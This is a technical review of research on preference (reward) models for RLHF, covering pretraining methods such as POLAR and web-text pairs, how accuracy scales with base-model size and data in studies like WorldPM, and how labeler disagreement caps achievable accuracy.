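The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. Any reward therefore amounts to a difference between two policies, the starting policy and the target policy. A model that measures such differences well could serve many purposes, with an example response standing in for the target policy. The training task follows only loosely from this formula, because the formula needs exact probabilities and POLAR is given only single responses.

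To make a training example, the team gave the opening of an ordinary document to one policy, which wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. A different policy wrote a third, $b$. The pool contained 184 policies, counting partly trained versions of one model. The preference model reads the opening $p$, a reference and a candidate, and its loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, a_1, a_2) - r(p, a_1, b)\big)$$

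This is the Bradley–Terry loss with "came from the same policy as the reference" in place of "preferred by a person."

Nothing in this stage teaches the model to prefer good policies over bad ones, so POLAR still needs human rankings. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. In fine-tuning, the best response became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best above the worst.

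On a benchmark of human preferences, a 1.8B model was 66.3% accurate after pretraining alone and 74.0% after fine-tuning. An off-the-shelf OpenAI tool that measured each candidate's similarity to the reference answer was 65.5% accurate, so pretraining alone had taught the model little about human preferences beyond resemblance to a good answer.

It was more useful as preparation. The team trained an 8B policy against several versions of the preference model and averaged the policy's results over 20 benchmarks:

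| Preference model | 1.8B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning only, without references | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The policy scored 56.5 before this training. Pretraining accounted for about half of the total gain for the 1.8B preference model and about a third for the 7B one. This differs from the pattern in Askell and colleagues' experiments, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

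The references also provide some supervision, because they were written by strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had already trained them to give good answers. Policy training used one reference for each of 1.25 million prompts. But copying the references can't explain the result by itself, because when Dou and colleagues fine-tuned the same policy directly on them, its average stayed at 56.4.

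The team also fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size or computation. It used five models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters:

$$L = 0.9 \cdot N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4 \cdot C^{-0.0342}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $C$ is the training computation, and $L$ is the loss on held-out examples. Both curves fit closely, with $R^2$ of about 0.99, but the exponents are small. A model with ten times as many parameters has about 9% lower loss, and halving the loss would take roughly 12 million times as many parameters. The loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, so preference accuracy may not follow the same curve. The 1.8B and 7B models also lie outside the fitted range.

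POLAR saves labels by spending computation. Pretraining the 7B model took about 160,000 GPU-hours, and fine-tuning it took about 8.

### Pairs from ordinary web text

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, needed neither votes nor a pool of policies. They cut mathematical web pages into chunks of 1,536 tokens, and treated the first 512 tokens of each as a prompt and the rest as a response. In a batch of 32 chunks, each prompt's true continuation counts as the preferred response and the other 31 continuations count as rejected, which makes 992 comparisons. For a batch of $B$ chunks with prompts $p_i$ and continuations $r_i$, the loss is

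$$L = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} -\log \sigma\big(s(p_i, r_i) - s(p_i, r_j)\big)$$

where $s$ is the score. A small penalty on large scores keeps the model from becoming overconfident on such noisy data. The whole run used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 chunks.

Recognizing the right continuation could be too easy to teach a model much if the wrong ones are about unrelated subjects, such as interest rates when the page is about triangles. A 3B model gained 0.8 points on RewardBench 2 when the researchers cut the text only at sentence boundaries, and 7.7 when they allowed cuts in mid-sentence. They attribute the difference to how each method fills a batch. Allowing mid-sentence cuts often puts neighboring chunks of the same page together, so the wrong continuations are on the right subject and the model has to follow the argument to reject them. The gain also rose with batch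 size, from 1.0 points with 8 chunks to 7.7 with 32.

The 7.7-point gain is an average over the benchmark. Mathematics rose by 16.1 points and safety by 5.4, although the training text was unrelated to safety. These are the best results reached at any time during training, so they somewhat overstate the improvement. The starting scores were also low. Most RewardBench 2 questions require picking the best of four responses, so guessing gives about 25%. The 3B model ended at 36.2%, while a Skywork-Reward-V2 model of the same size, trained on labeled comparisons, scores 74.7%.

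A 7B model reached 57.0%, but it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. The phrase "without human supervision" therefore describes only the new training. The team used this model to train two policies on math problems and included a control in which the new scoring layer kept its random initial weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

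| Source of the reward | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| 7B model, untrained scoring layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Same model after web-text training | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B, labeled comparisons | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B, labeled comparisons | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

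The web-trained model performs about as well as the two models trained on labeled data, and beats both on GSM8K with the larger policy. But on MATH, the 3B policy improved by 15.2 points with the web-trained model and by 13.1 with an untrained scoring layer, so most of that improvement can't be attributed to the web text. Training helped in all four cases, as Fan and colleagues say, but it added only 0.7 to 2.1 points. Even a random readout of a capable model's hidden states may track something useful, such as whether a response reaches an answer in the required format.

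Avoiding the errors and biases of human and machine labelers is a better reason to use the method than saving money. The team estimates that GPT-4o could label all 340,025 pairs in a popular dataset for only about $726.

### How much is already in the base model?

If web text or an untrained layer can go this far, the starting model must already contain much of what a preference model needs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks this more directly by leaving models that read both images and text unchanged and training only the scoring layer. The layer was trained to score a web caption above a copy with a small error, such as a blue fence where the picture shows a red one. With a 2B model, this meant training just 2,048 parameters. With a 32B model, the method beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on one benchmark of image-related preferences and roughly matched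 it on two others. Larger models did better on all three. The scoring layer is too small to store much knowledge about images, so it must rely on distinctions the model already makes. These starting models were also instruction-tuned, so some of those distinctions may come from earlier human feedback.

What the layer read out depended on the pairs it was trained on. When the wrong caption belonged to a different image, the layer ranked 99% of its training pairs correctly but did worse on a benchmark than the model had before training. Edited captions made good pairs, but two layers trained on different halves of the same set still differed by 6.4 points at judging whether a response describes things that aren't in the image, even though their benchmark accuracy was similar.

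Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and had a pretrained model label its own comparisons. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and adds others one at a time. It looks for a set of labels that has no contradictions, such as A beating B and B beating A, and in which the model can predict each label from the rest. On comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, a 70B model trained on its own labels agreed with the majority vote of four people more often than one trained on ordinary crowdworkers' labels. Size mattered again on a test of truthfulness, where self-labeling did moderately worse than correct labels with an 8B model and about as well with a 70B one.

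The team then used 5,000 self-labeled pairs to build a preference model from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and used that model to train an assistant. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic preference model, so the result doesn't show directly what people would have preferred.

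Wen and colleagues also built a task that they expected to fail. They imagined a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. Self-labeling did no better than chance, because the model had no reason to associate mentioning the sun with being a better poem. Human labels are still necessary for preferences specific to a person, company or policy. Even in the successful experiments, people supplied the criterion by asking which response was more "helpful, harmless, and honest."

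Labels also have to correct preferences that a preference model inherits from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that preference models built from Llama and Gemma base models differ systematically in the values their scores favor. The same differences appear in the probabilities that the base models assign to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own preference models from both families and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

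## How much more accurate does a preference model become as its base model grows?

Doubling the size of the base model has raised the preference model's accuracy by about 0.5 to 3 percentage points. Most estimates for everyday chat are at the low end. The gains have often been larger when judging a response takes knowledge.

### Early measurements on summaries

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained seven preference models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and by about 1.1 points with each doubling of the number of comparisons. At those rates, doubling the model size would raise accuracy about as much as tripling the data, and going from the smallest model to the largest would add about 11 points.

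They also tested two of their preference models on several harder tasks. In one, labelers had made small edits to improve a summary, and the model had to score the edited version above the original. In another, the model had to score a summary above a copy with the people's roles reversed.

| Test | 1.3B model | 6.7B model | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of news articles | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
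| Edited summary against the original | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Correct summary against one with roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% | not reported |

The larger model has about five times as many parameters, or 2.4 doublings, so the 1.8-point rule predicts a gain of 4.3 points. The actual gains were 4.1, 3.4 and 4.3 points. These similar gains removed very different shares of the errors. On reversed roles, the error rate fell by more than half, from 7.1% to 2.8%. On news articles, the larger model still disagreed with labelers about a third of the time, which is about as often as labelers disagreed with each other.

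The 6.7B model also kept a bias towards long summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time and the model only 62.6%.

### Is a larger language model already a better judge?

Stiennon and colleagues found that larger supervised summarizers, which had not been trained on comparisons, did not reliably agree more with labelers about which summary was better. They scored each summary by the probability that the summarizer gave it. On pairs of summaries from their feedback-trained policies, these scores matched labelers' choices no more than half the time, while the preference models matched them 62% of the time.

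Askell and colleagues made a broader comparison in 2021, using models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For each task, they trained one set of models to imitate the better text in each pair and another on the full pairs with the preference loss. The imitation models ranked two texts by average log probability per token.

The preference models did much better on three tasks where quality is a matter of degree: choosing between summaries, picking the most sensible continuation in HellaSwag, and judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it. Their advantage on these tasks tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally at every size on six tasks with right-or-wrong answers: checking code, predicting the missing last word of a passage, and four sets of ethics questions.

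For the code task, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had language models write new versions, and ran the tests to see which versions worked. The preference models trained on pairs of working and broken code, and the imitation models trained on working code alone. Each model ranked 100 new attempts at each function it was tested on, and the team checked whether the top-ranked attempts worked. Also training on broken code gave the preference models little advantage.

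Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off in imitation learning. When quality comes in degrees, an imitation model must either train on only the best texts, which discards most of the data, or learn to copy mediocre ones too. This trade-off doesn't arise when code is judged only on whether it works. Their base models had also already trained on a lot of Python, which made imitation a strong competitor.

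The division into two kinds of task is not clear-cut. HellaSwag has one correct answer per question, but the team counted it as a ranking task because the other answers are less sensible rather than strictly wrong. With only three ranking tasks, reclassifying one would weaken the pattern. Still, size helps a preference model most when it also has comparisons to learn from, and the advantage was large on summaries, the task closest to RLHF.

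### A formula for size and data

Bai and colleagues trained preference models of the same seven sizes on their crowdworkers' comparisons. For helpfulness, they found that accuracy roughly follows

$$A \approx 0.72 + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of comparisons and $P$ is the number of parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 80,000 comparisons, would therefore be 72% accurate.

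The formula doesn't state which logarithm it uses, and the answer changes the result. Elsewhere in the paper, the team writes that log(64) is about 4.2, which is true only of the natural logarithm. (The base-10 logarithm of 64 is 1.8 and the base-2 logarithm is 6.) With natural logarithms:

- Doubling the parameters adds 0.007 × 0.693, or about 0.5 percentage points.
- Multiplying the parameters by a thousand adds 0.007 × 6.91, or about 4.8 points.
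- Doubling the comparisons adds 0.015 × 0.693, or about 1.0 point.

With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of 65.7% for the smallest model, with 13 million parameters, and 71.5% for the largest, with 52 billion. A 4,000-fold increase in size therefore adds less than six points. Reaching 80% would take about 92,000 times as many parameters as the 100-billion-parameter reference model if only size increased, or about 17 million comparisons if only data increased. Neither extrapolation is safe, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and so can't keep rising linearly with the logarithm of size or data, but both show how slow the trend is.

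This is the opposite of the earlier result on summaries, where doubling the model raised accuracy more than doubling the data did. The gain from doubling the data was similar in the two projects (1.1 and 1.0 points), but the gain from doubling the model was almost four times as large in the summary project (1.8 points versus 0.5). The crowdworkers' labels were noisier, which lowers the accuracy any model can reach. But noise should have shrunk the gain from data as well, so it probably isn't the full explanation.

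Bai and colleagues also trained their preference models on the summary comparisons from 2020, but neither the formula nor any other simple trend fitted the results. The models' behavior changed sharply somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, which includes the sizes where this change occurred. Their average gain of 1.8 points per doubling may therefore include a sudden jump. If so, it would overstate the gain from making an already large model larger.

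Nobody has established what causes the jump. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the summaries being generated by a model with about 6 billion parameters. Perhaps a much smaller model can't follow the differences between two summaries from a stronger model. The helpfulness data counts against this idea, because nearly all of those responses came from 52B models and the smaller preference models still followed a fairly smooth trend.

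Larger preference models were also less sensitive to the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness data in their training, a benefit that average accuracy does not show. Giving harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter model and by only 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. A developer with a large base model can therefore get the mixture somewhat wrong and lose little accuracy.

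### ChatGLM: 6B against 32B

Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) reported results from a Chinese chat service run by Zhipu AI in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. They trained preference models from a 6B and a 32B model on 221,866 comparisons. On a separate test set with carefully checked labels, the 6B model was 59% accurate and the 32B model 65%.

Hou and colleagues compared these figures with Meta's for its Llama 2 preference models, which were about 61% accurate at 7B and 13B and 64% at 70B. They concluded that the gain from size was marginal and that scaling may be reaching a limit.

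Their own numbers don't support this very well. Accuracy rose six points with a model five times as large, which is more than either earlier trend predicts (1.2 points from the helpfulness formula and 4.3 from the summary rule). The Llama 2 figures look more like a plateau, with a gain of three points for a tenfold increase in size, but Meta measured them on different comparisons. Sampling error also makes the six-point gain uncertain. The test set came from the tasks in the team's human evaluation, which had 400 instructions. If it contained one pair for each instruction, the standard error on each accuracy would be about 2.4 points, and the true gain could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

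Preference models remained far from perfect agreement with people. The 32B model agreed with the annotators on about 65% of pairs, but it was still useful for training. People preferred the resulting 32B policy to its supervised version in 30% of cases, preferred the supervised version in 15%, and called the rest ties.

### WorldPM: 15 million comparisons from a forum

In the 2025 WorldPM project, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba and Fudan University tested whether training on forum votes follows a scaling law when both the data and the model are large enough.

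They began by choosing a forum. From each of Stack Exchange, Reddit and the question-and-answer site Quora, they took 800,000 pairs of responses to the same post, and counted the response with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as preferred. They trained the same 7B base model on each set and tested it on five collections of comparisons:

- **Arena votes** come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the responses of two chatbots.
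- **Known answers** are an average over five sets of questions, in which one response is correct and the other isn't.
- **RMB** contains choices made mainly by GPT-4, with people checking them.
- **RewardBench and RM-Bench** mix chat, reasoning or mathematics, code and safety.

| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, an existing 8B preference model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
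| Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Known answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Stack Exchange won on every test and came close to ArmoRM on several, although its users were voting on answers to technical questions, not chatbot responses. The mathematics board did about as well as the whole site. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that general preferences transfer between subjects. The preferences that transfer may be fairly specific, such as favoring answers that are correct and address the question, since voters on a mathematics forum care a great deal about both.

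For the main experiment, the team collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and trained base models of 1.5B, 7B and 72B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on test comparisons, which depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that ranks 65% of pairs correctly has an average loss of 0.65 if it gives each of its choices a probability of 65%. If it gives each choice 90% instead, its accuracy is unchanged but its loss is 0.87, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. A flat or rising loss can therefore mean that a model is making more mistakes, or only that it has become too confident.

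#### Where the loss fell and where it didn't

The clearest improvement was on tests with planted flaws, where the worse response might be well written but off topic, incomplete, or altered to contain a factual error. Loss fell as a power law at all three model sizes, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion. The team suggests that preference models may rate these flawed responses too highly partly because they were trained on too little data.

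On six tests with known answers, the trend depended on model size. The tests covered programming, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and following exact instructions.

- The 1.5B model did not improve on any of them as training went on.
- The 7B model improved slightly on one programming test and on instruction following, but its loss rose on harder tests, including one of graduate-level science questions.
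- The 72B model improved on all six.

The likely reason is that forum votes can train a model to score answers on correctness but can't supply the knowledge needed to recognize a correct one. Without the relevant chemistry knowledge, a model has to score an answer by how it sounds. Wang and colleagues call the pattern emergence, a term for abilities that appear only in larger models. But the data cover only three model sizes across a 48-fold range, so they can't show whether the ability appears suddenly or builds up gradually.

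Subjective tests showed no such trend. Their labels came from Arena votes, GPT-4's choices in RMB, and HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons by trained annotators who followed written guidelines. At every model size, loss leveled off early or rose with more training data. The 1.5B model differed clearly from the 7B and 72B models, which were hard to tell apart. Taken at face value, these results weaken the case for scaling, because developers need preference models most for subjective judgments.

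#### Does style explain the missing trend?

Wang and colleagues think the tests are part of the reason measured accuracy stops rising. Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4, who supply the labels, both tend to favor long, heavily formatted responses. If a preference model learns to ignore style, it will disagree with those labels more often and seem to have stopped improving.

The first half of this account has good support. The team measured how often the model chose the longer response. Early in training, the model relied on length more than the voters did, but this reliance tended to fall with more data and larger models. When voters had preferred the longer response, the model's accuracy was 82% very early in training and then stayed about the same. When they had preferred the shorter one, its accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly for the rest of training. So the model first learned that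 voters usually prefer longer responses, then spent most of its training learning the exceptions.

To test whether style also explains the flat results, the team combined the preference model's score with four measures of style: length in tokens, and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each pair, the combined score is

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two preference model scores and $Z$ lists the differences in style. Each style difference is relative to the total, so a response of 300 tokens against one of 100 gets (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5, before a final normalization. The team chose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to predict the test labels as well as possible. This gives every preference model the same chance to profit from the labelers' taste in style, so the remaining differences between models should reflect content.

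With this correction for style, the 72B model did better than the 7B model except on GPT-4's choices, where it stayed slightly behind. The uncorrected results had therefore understated the benefit of size.

In a second experiment with similar results, the team generated 256 responses to each prompt with a 7B policy and had the preference models pick the best. The 72B model picked shorter responses than the 7B model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, the 72B model's picks scored clearly higher, and their scores kept rising until the model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge simply chooses the output people would like best, scores mostly tracked length, and the two models were hard to tell apart. The 72B model's score there peaked after only 600,000 pairs.

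But style doesn't explain why more training data failed to help, because the loss stayed flat even after correcting for style. The clearest evidence is HelpSteer2, where the correction hardly changed the results and the loss still showed no trend. Overconfidence can't be the main cause either, because choosing $\alpha$ rescales all the scores, which would fix scores that were simply too far apart.

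Wang and colleagues leave this question open. They suspect that forum votes conflict with the test labels in other ways, and note that they controlled only for length and formatting, not for things like emotional tone or culture. A simpler possibility is that votes on technical answers contain limited information about what people want from a chatbot, and that a few million pairs are enough to learn it. Disagreement among labelers also limits how low the loss can go. Wang and colleagues conclude that better labeling will improve subjective judgments more than further pretraining on votes.

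### What a tenfold larger base model adds after fine-tuning

WorldPM also measures the effect of size more directly, by fine-tuning the 7B and 72B base models on the same three preference datasets: HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 comparisons), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and RLHFlow (about 800,000). The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the 72B model instead of the 7B one. These models were not trained on forum data, and the scores are corrected for style.

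| Test | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena votes | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.0 |
| Expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +6.7 | +6.8 | +11.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | −1.1 | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| Polished but faulty responses (OffsetBias) | +4.3 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | −3.3 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Each time the base model doubles in size, accuracy on Arena votes rises by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The helpfulness formula from 2022 gives 0.5, which is surprisingly close given that the base models, data and kind of voter were all different. On expert knowledge, the gain was 2.0 to 3.3 points per doubling. Together, the two rows suggest that a larger base model mainly helps a preference model detect wrong responses, and helps less with predicting which of two acceptable responses someone will like.

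The other rows show that a larger base model does not always help. The larger model was slightly worse on RMB's harmlessness test with all three datasets and about equal to the smaller one in mathematics. Base models of the same size can also differ, so a comparison within one family may not hold for another.

Starting from a model already trained on the forum pairs usually raised accuracy further. The paper reports some improvements as relative changes, so a rise from 63.3% to 64.9% on Arena votes appears as 2.54% rather than 1.6 percentage points. The next table gives the gains in points. The rows for known answers average eight tests of programming, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

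| Gain from forum training | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback | RLHFlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, known answers | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| 72B, known answers | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| 7B, Arena votes | +1.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| 72B, Arena votes | +1.9 | +1.8 | +0.8 |

On questions with known answers, the larger model gained twice as much from forum training as the smaller one when 7,000 comparisons were used, but only half as much with 800,000. The result with 7,000 fits what Askell and colleagues had found with 500 comparisons, when this kind of training helped only models above about a billion parameters. The result with 800,000 suggests that a large model with plenty of comparisons has less left to learn from forum votes. Accuracy on Arena votes improved in all six cases, even though forum training alone had shown no trend there. The forum data therefore taught the models something useful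 for subjective judgments, but they needed preference data closer to the task to apply it. The 72B model's results on safety tests were mixed.

Alibaba then trained a 32B policy against each kind of 72B preference model in its own RLHF pipeline. The policy trained with the forum-prepared model scored higher on all five of the company's internal tests, by 1.1 points (open questions) to 7.9 points (programming). The differences on the public benchmarks were smaller, such as 91.1 against 93.1 on Arena Hard. AI judges did much of the scoring, so these results are weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

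### Scaling studies from 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 replace human labelers with a larger model. This makes it easy to produce a lot of consistent data, but the accuracies aren't comparable with those above. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, for example, the 4B judge matched 83% of the 32B reference judge's labels, while the reference judge matched 79% of held-out choices based on Reddit votes. The 4B judge had the easier task because one model's choices are more consistent than a crowd's.

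Raychev and colleagues trained judges at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference judge more often than judges that answered immediately, although the gap varied. Both kinds were far more accurate than the same models before training. Taking a majority vote over 5 or 16 attempts by a reasoning judge raised accuracy slightly further. These results are for one task and one family of base models, and may not hold for others.

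The other study concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a 70B preference model label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained preference models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on them. Instead of accuracy, they measured how much a policy's true quality, as scored by the 70B model, could improve when it was optimized against each smaller model. If the policy is free to move far enough from its starting point, the improvement grows roughly as

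$$\Delta \propto \sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

The formula comes from treating training as a search for good responses. Each comparison involves two responses, so $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ responses is expected to be at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. This bound grows very slowly with $n$ because responses become rare so quickly as their quality rises. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable improvement by about 12%, and going to a million raises it by about another 10%.

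The same form fitted all three model sizes closely, and far better than growth in proportion to the data or to its square root. Over this sevenfold range, returns from more comparisons diminished even with larger base models. Aouad and colleagues didn't test preference models above 4B, where WorldPM's gains on tests of knowledge appeared.

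## What limits accuracy however large the base model is?

### Labelers disagree

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, and a preference model can't match all of them. This puts a ceiling on its accuracy. Suppose that a share $p$ of a population of labelers prefers the first response in a pair, and that the label comes from one labeler picked at random, which is how *Judging with Confidence* (2025) models preference data. The preference model doesn't know who will give the label. If it scores the first response higher, it is right with probability $p$. If it scores the second higher, it is right with probability $1-p$. The best possible accuracy on that pair is therefore

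$$\max(p,\; 1-p)$$

and the ceiling for a dataset is the average of this over its pairs. Here is a made-up dataset of five pairs:

| Pair | Share preferring the first response ($p$) | Best possible accuracy | Chance that two labelers agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 52% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| E | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Average | | 71% | 63.7% |

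Even a preference model that knew every value of $p$ exactly would be only 71% accurate here.

The agreement rates in the last column are lower than the ceiling because a preference model can predict the majority choice every time, while an individual labeler is sometimes in the minority. Two labelers agree if both pick the first response or both pick the second, which happens with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for disagreement, $(1-\mu^2)/2$, where $\mu = 2p-1$ runs from −1 to 1. Agreement is therefore $(1+\mu^2)/2$, and the ceiling is $(1+|\mu|)/2$. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the ceiling is at least as high as the agreement rate.

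It is tempting to treat the agreement rate as the ceiling, but an agreement rate $a$ only narrows the ceiling to a range:

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The 66.9% agreement between labelers on news summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work puts the ceiling on accuracy somewhere between 67% and 79%. It is about 67% if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 79% if every pair is equally contested. Their 6.7B model, at 66.5%, may therefore have had a lot of room to improve.

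Nobody knows $p$ for most real pairs, but researchers can set it when a gold model supplies the labels. In part of their 2026 study, Aouad and colleagues converted the difference between the gold model's two scores into a probability and used it to draw each label at random. Of 300,000 labels, 33.6% favored the response the gold model had scored lower. The gold model would agree with only 66.4% of the labels, even though it always picks the more likely one. No preference model of any size could be expected to do better on fresh labels drawn the same way.

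### How often people agree

Reported agreement rates are mostly between 70% and 80%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, gives separate figures for the screened contractors who labeled the training data and for a second group who took no screening test. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had 16 experts with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement on 300 samples from a dataset that language models had labeled. The last column below applies the formula above and assumes that each test label comes from one labeler.

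| Labelers | Agreement with each other | Possible range of the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's summary labelers, 2020 | 72% | 72–83% |
| InstructGPT, screened, 2022 | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT, unscreened, 2022 | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| *TaP*'s human annotators, 2025 | nearly 80% | about 80–89% |
| Experts on research reports, 2026 | 71.4% | 71–83% |

The table leaves out the 63% from Bai and colleagues because the formula doesn't apply to agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who may have wanted different things.

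InstructGPT's preference models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy. When trained on four of five groups of labelers and tested on the fifth, they were 69.6% accurate. So nearly three points of accuracy came from learning the tastes of particular people.

Lv and colleagues trained language models to write a list of weighted criteria for each research question, which another model used to score the reports. Their best version picked the experts' preferred report 65.7% of the time. They treat the 71.4% agreement rate between experts as a practical upper bound on accuracy, and conclude that most of the remaining errors come from ambiguous pairs. This doesn't follow, because their test labels are majority votes of at least three experts, and a majority is more predictable than one person. If 80% of experts prefer a report, a majority of three will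 pick it about 90% of the time. The ceiling could be as high as 92%.

Their results suggest that general ability can't replace knowledge of what the labelers like. GPT-5, which had not trained on these comparisons, was right about 60% of the time, while a trained 14B model reached 65.2%. The experts agreed with each other about 75% of the time on law and regulation and 67% on the arts (converted from a statistic that corrects for chance), so the limit on accuracy probably depends on the mix of questions too.

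Label noise doesn't explain all of a preference model's errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had three doctoral students each judge 50 of the RewardBench items that its ten best preference models most often got wrong. The students' majority judgment matched the benchmark's label on 98% of them. Nearly all of these errors were therefore the models' own, and a better base model could in principle correct them.

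A larger base model can thus bring accuracy closer to the ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. The resulting preference model can still be more accurate than the typical labeler. Bai and colleagues cite an average human score of 75% on the small test set where their preference model reached 86%.

Raising the limit on accuracy requires different labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, and that researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images, raised the share of comparisons without disagreement from 63% to 75% by using clearer instructions.

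Some disagreement would remain whatever the instructions, because people want different things. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* separates this from inconsistency by asking the same person twice. Suppose that half of the labelers always prefer a short answer and half always prefer a long one. Two labelers picked at random then disagree half the time, but each person always gives the same answer when asked again. If everyone chose at random instead, people would disagree with themselves half the time too. An ordinary preference model can't exceed 50% accuracy in either case. When tastes are fixed, a model that knew who the labeler was could reach 100%, but adding parameters doesn't supply that information.

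### Labelers who can't see the difference

Labelers can also split evenly because they don't notice that one response is better. Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the more helpful and honest response at each turn. They collected about 6,000 comparisons and converted them to Elo ratings. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion.

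Askell and colleagues don't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blame the crowdworkers' training and incentives, since the workers had only simple instructions and an implicit reason to finish quickly. The experiment had no better-trained group to test this interpretation. The crowdworkers' requests may also have been too easy to show the larger model's advantages.

Bai and colleagues warn that human feedback doesn't properly penalize subtle errors that raters are likely to miss. For example, when asked for the origin of the word "gaol," their assistant fluently traced it to the Old French "gaolie" and the Medieval Latin "gaolium," whereas a professional writer gave "gayole" and "gabiola." Most readers would need a reference book to notice the assistant's mistakes. Bai and colleagues advise against relying on human feedback for honesty or for any other goal where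 human judgment isn't the best source of information.

A larger base model is more likely to have learned the right etymology, but the comparisons have to reward the preference model for using that knowledge. If labelers choose at random between accurate and inaccurate etymologies, the comparisons provide no such reward. If labelers pick the accurate answer even slightly more often, a preference model with enough data could learn to favor accuracy more consistently than they do.

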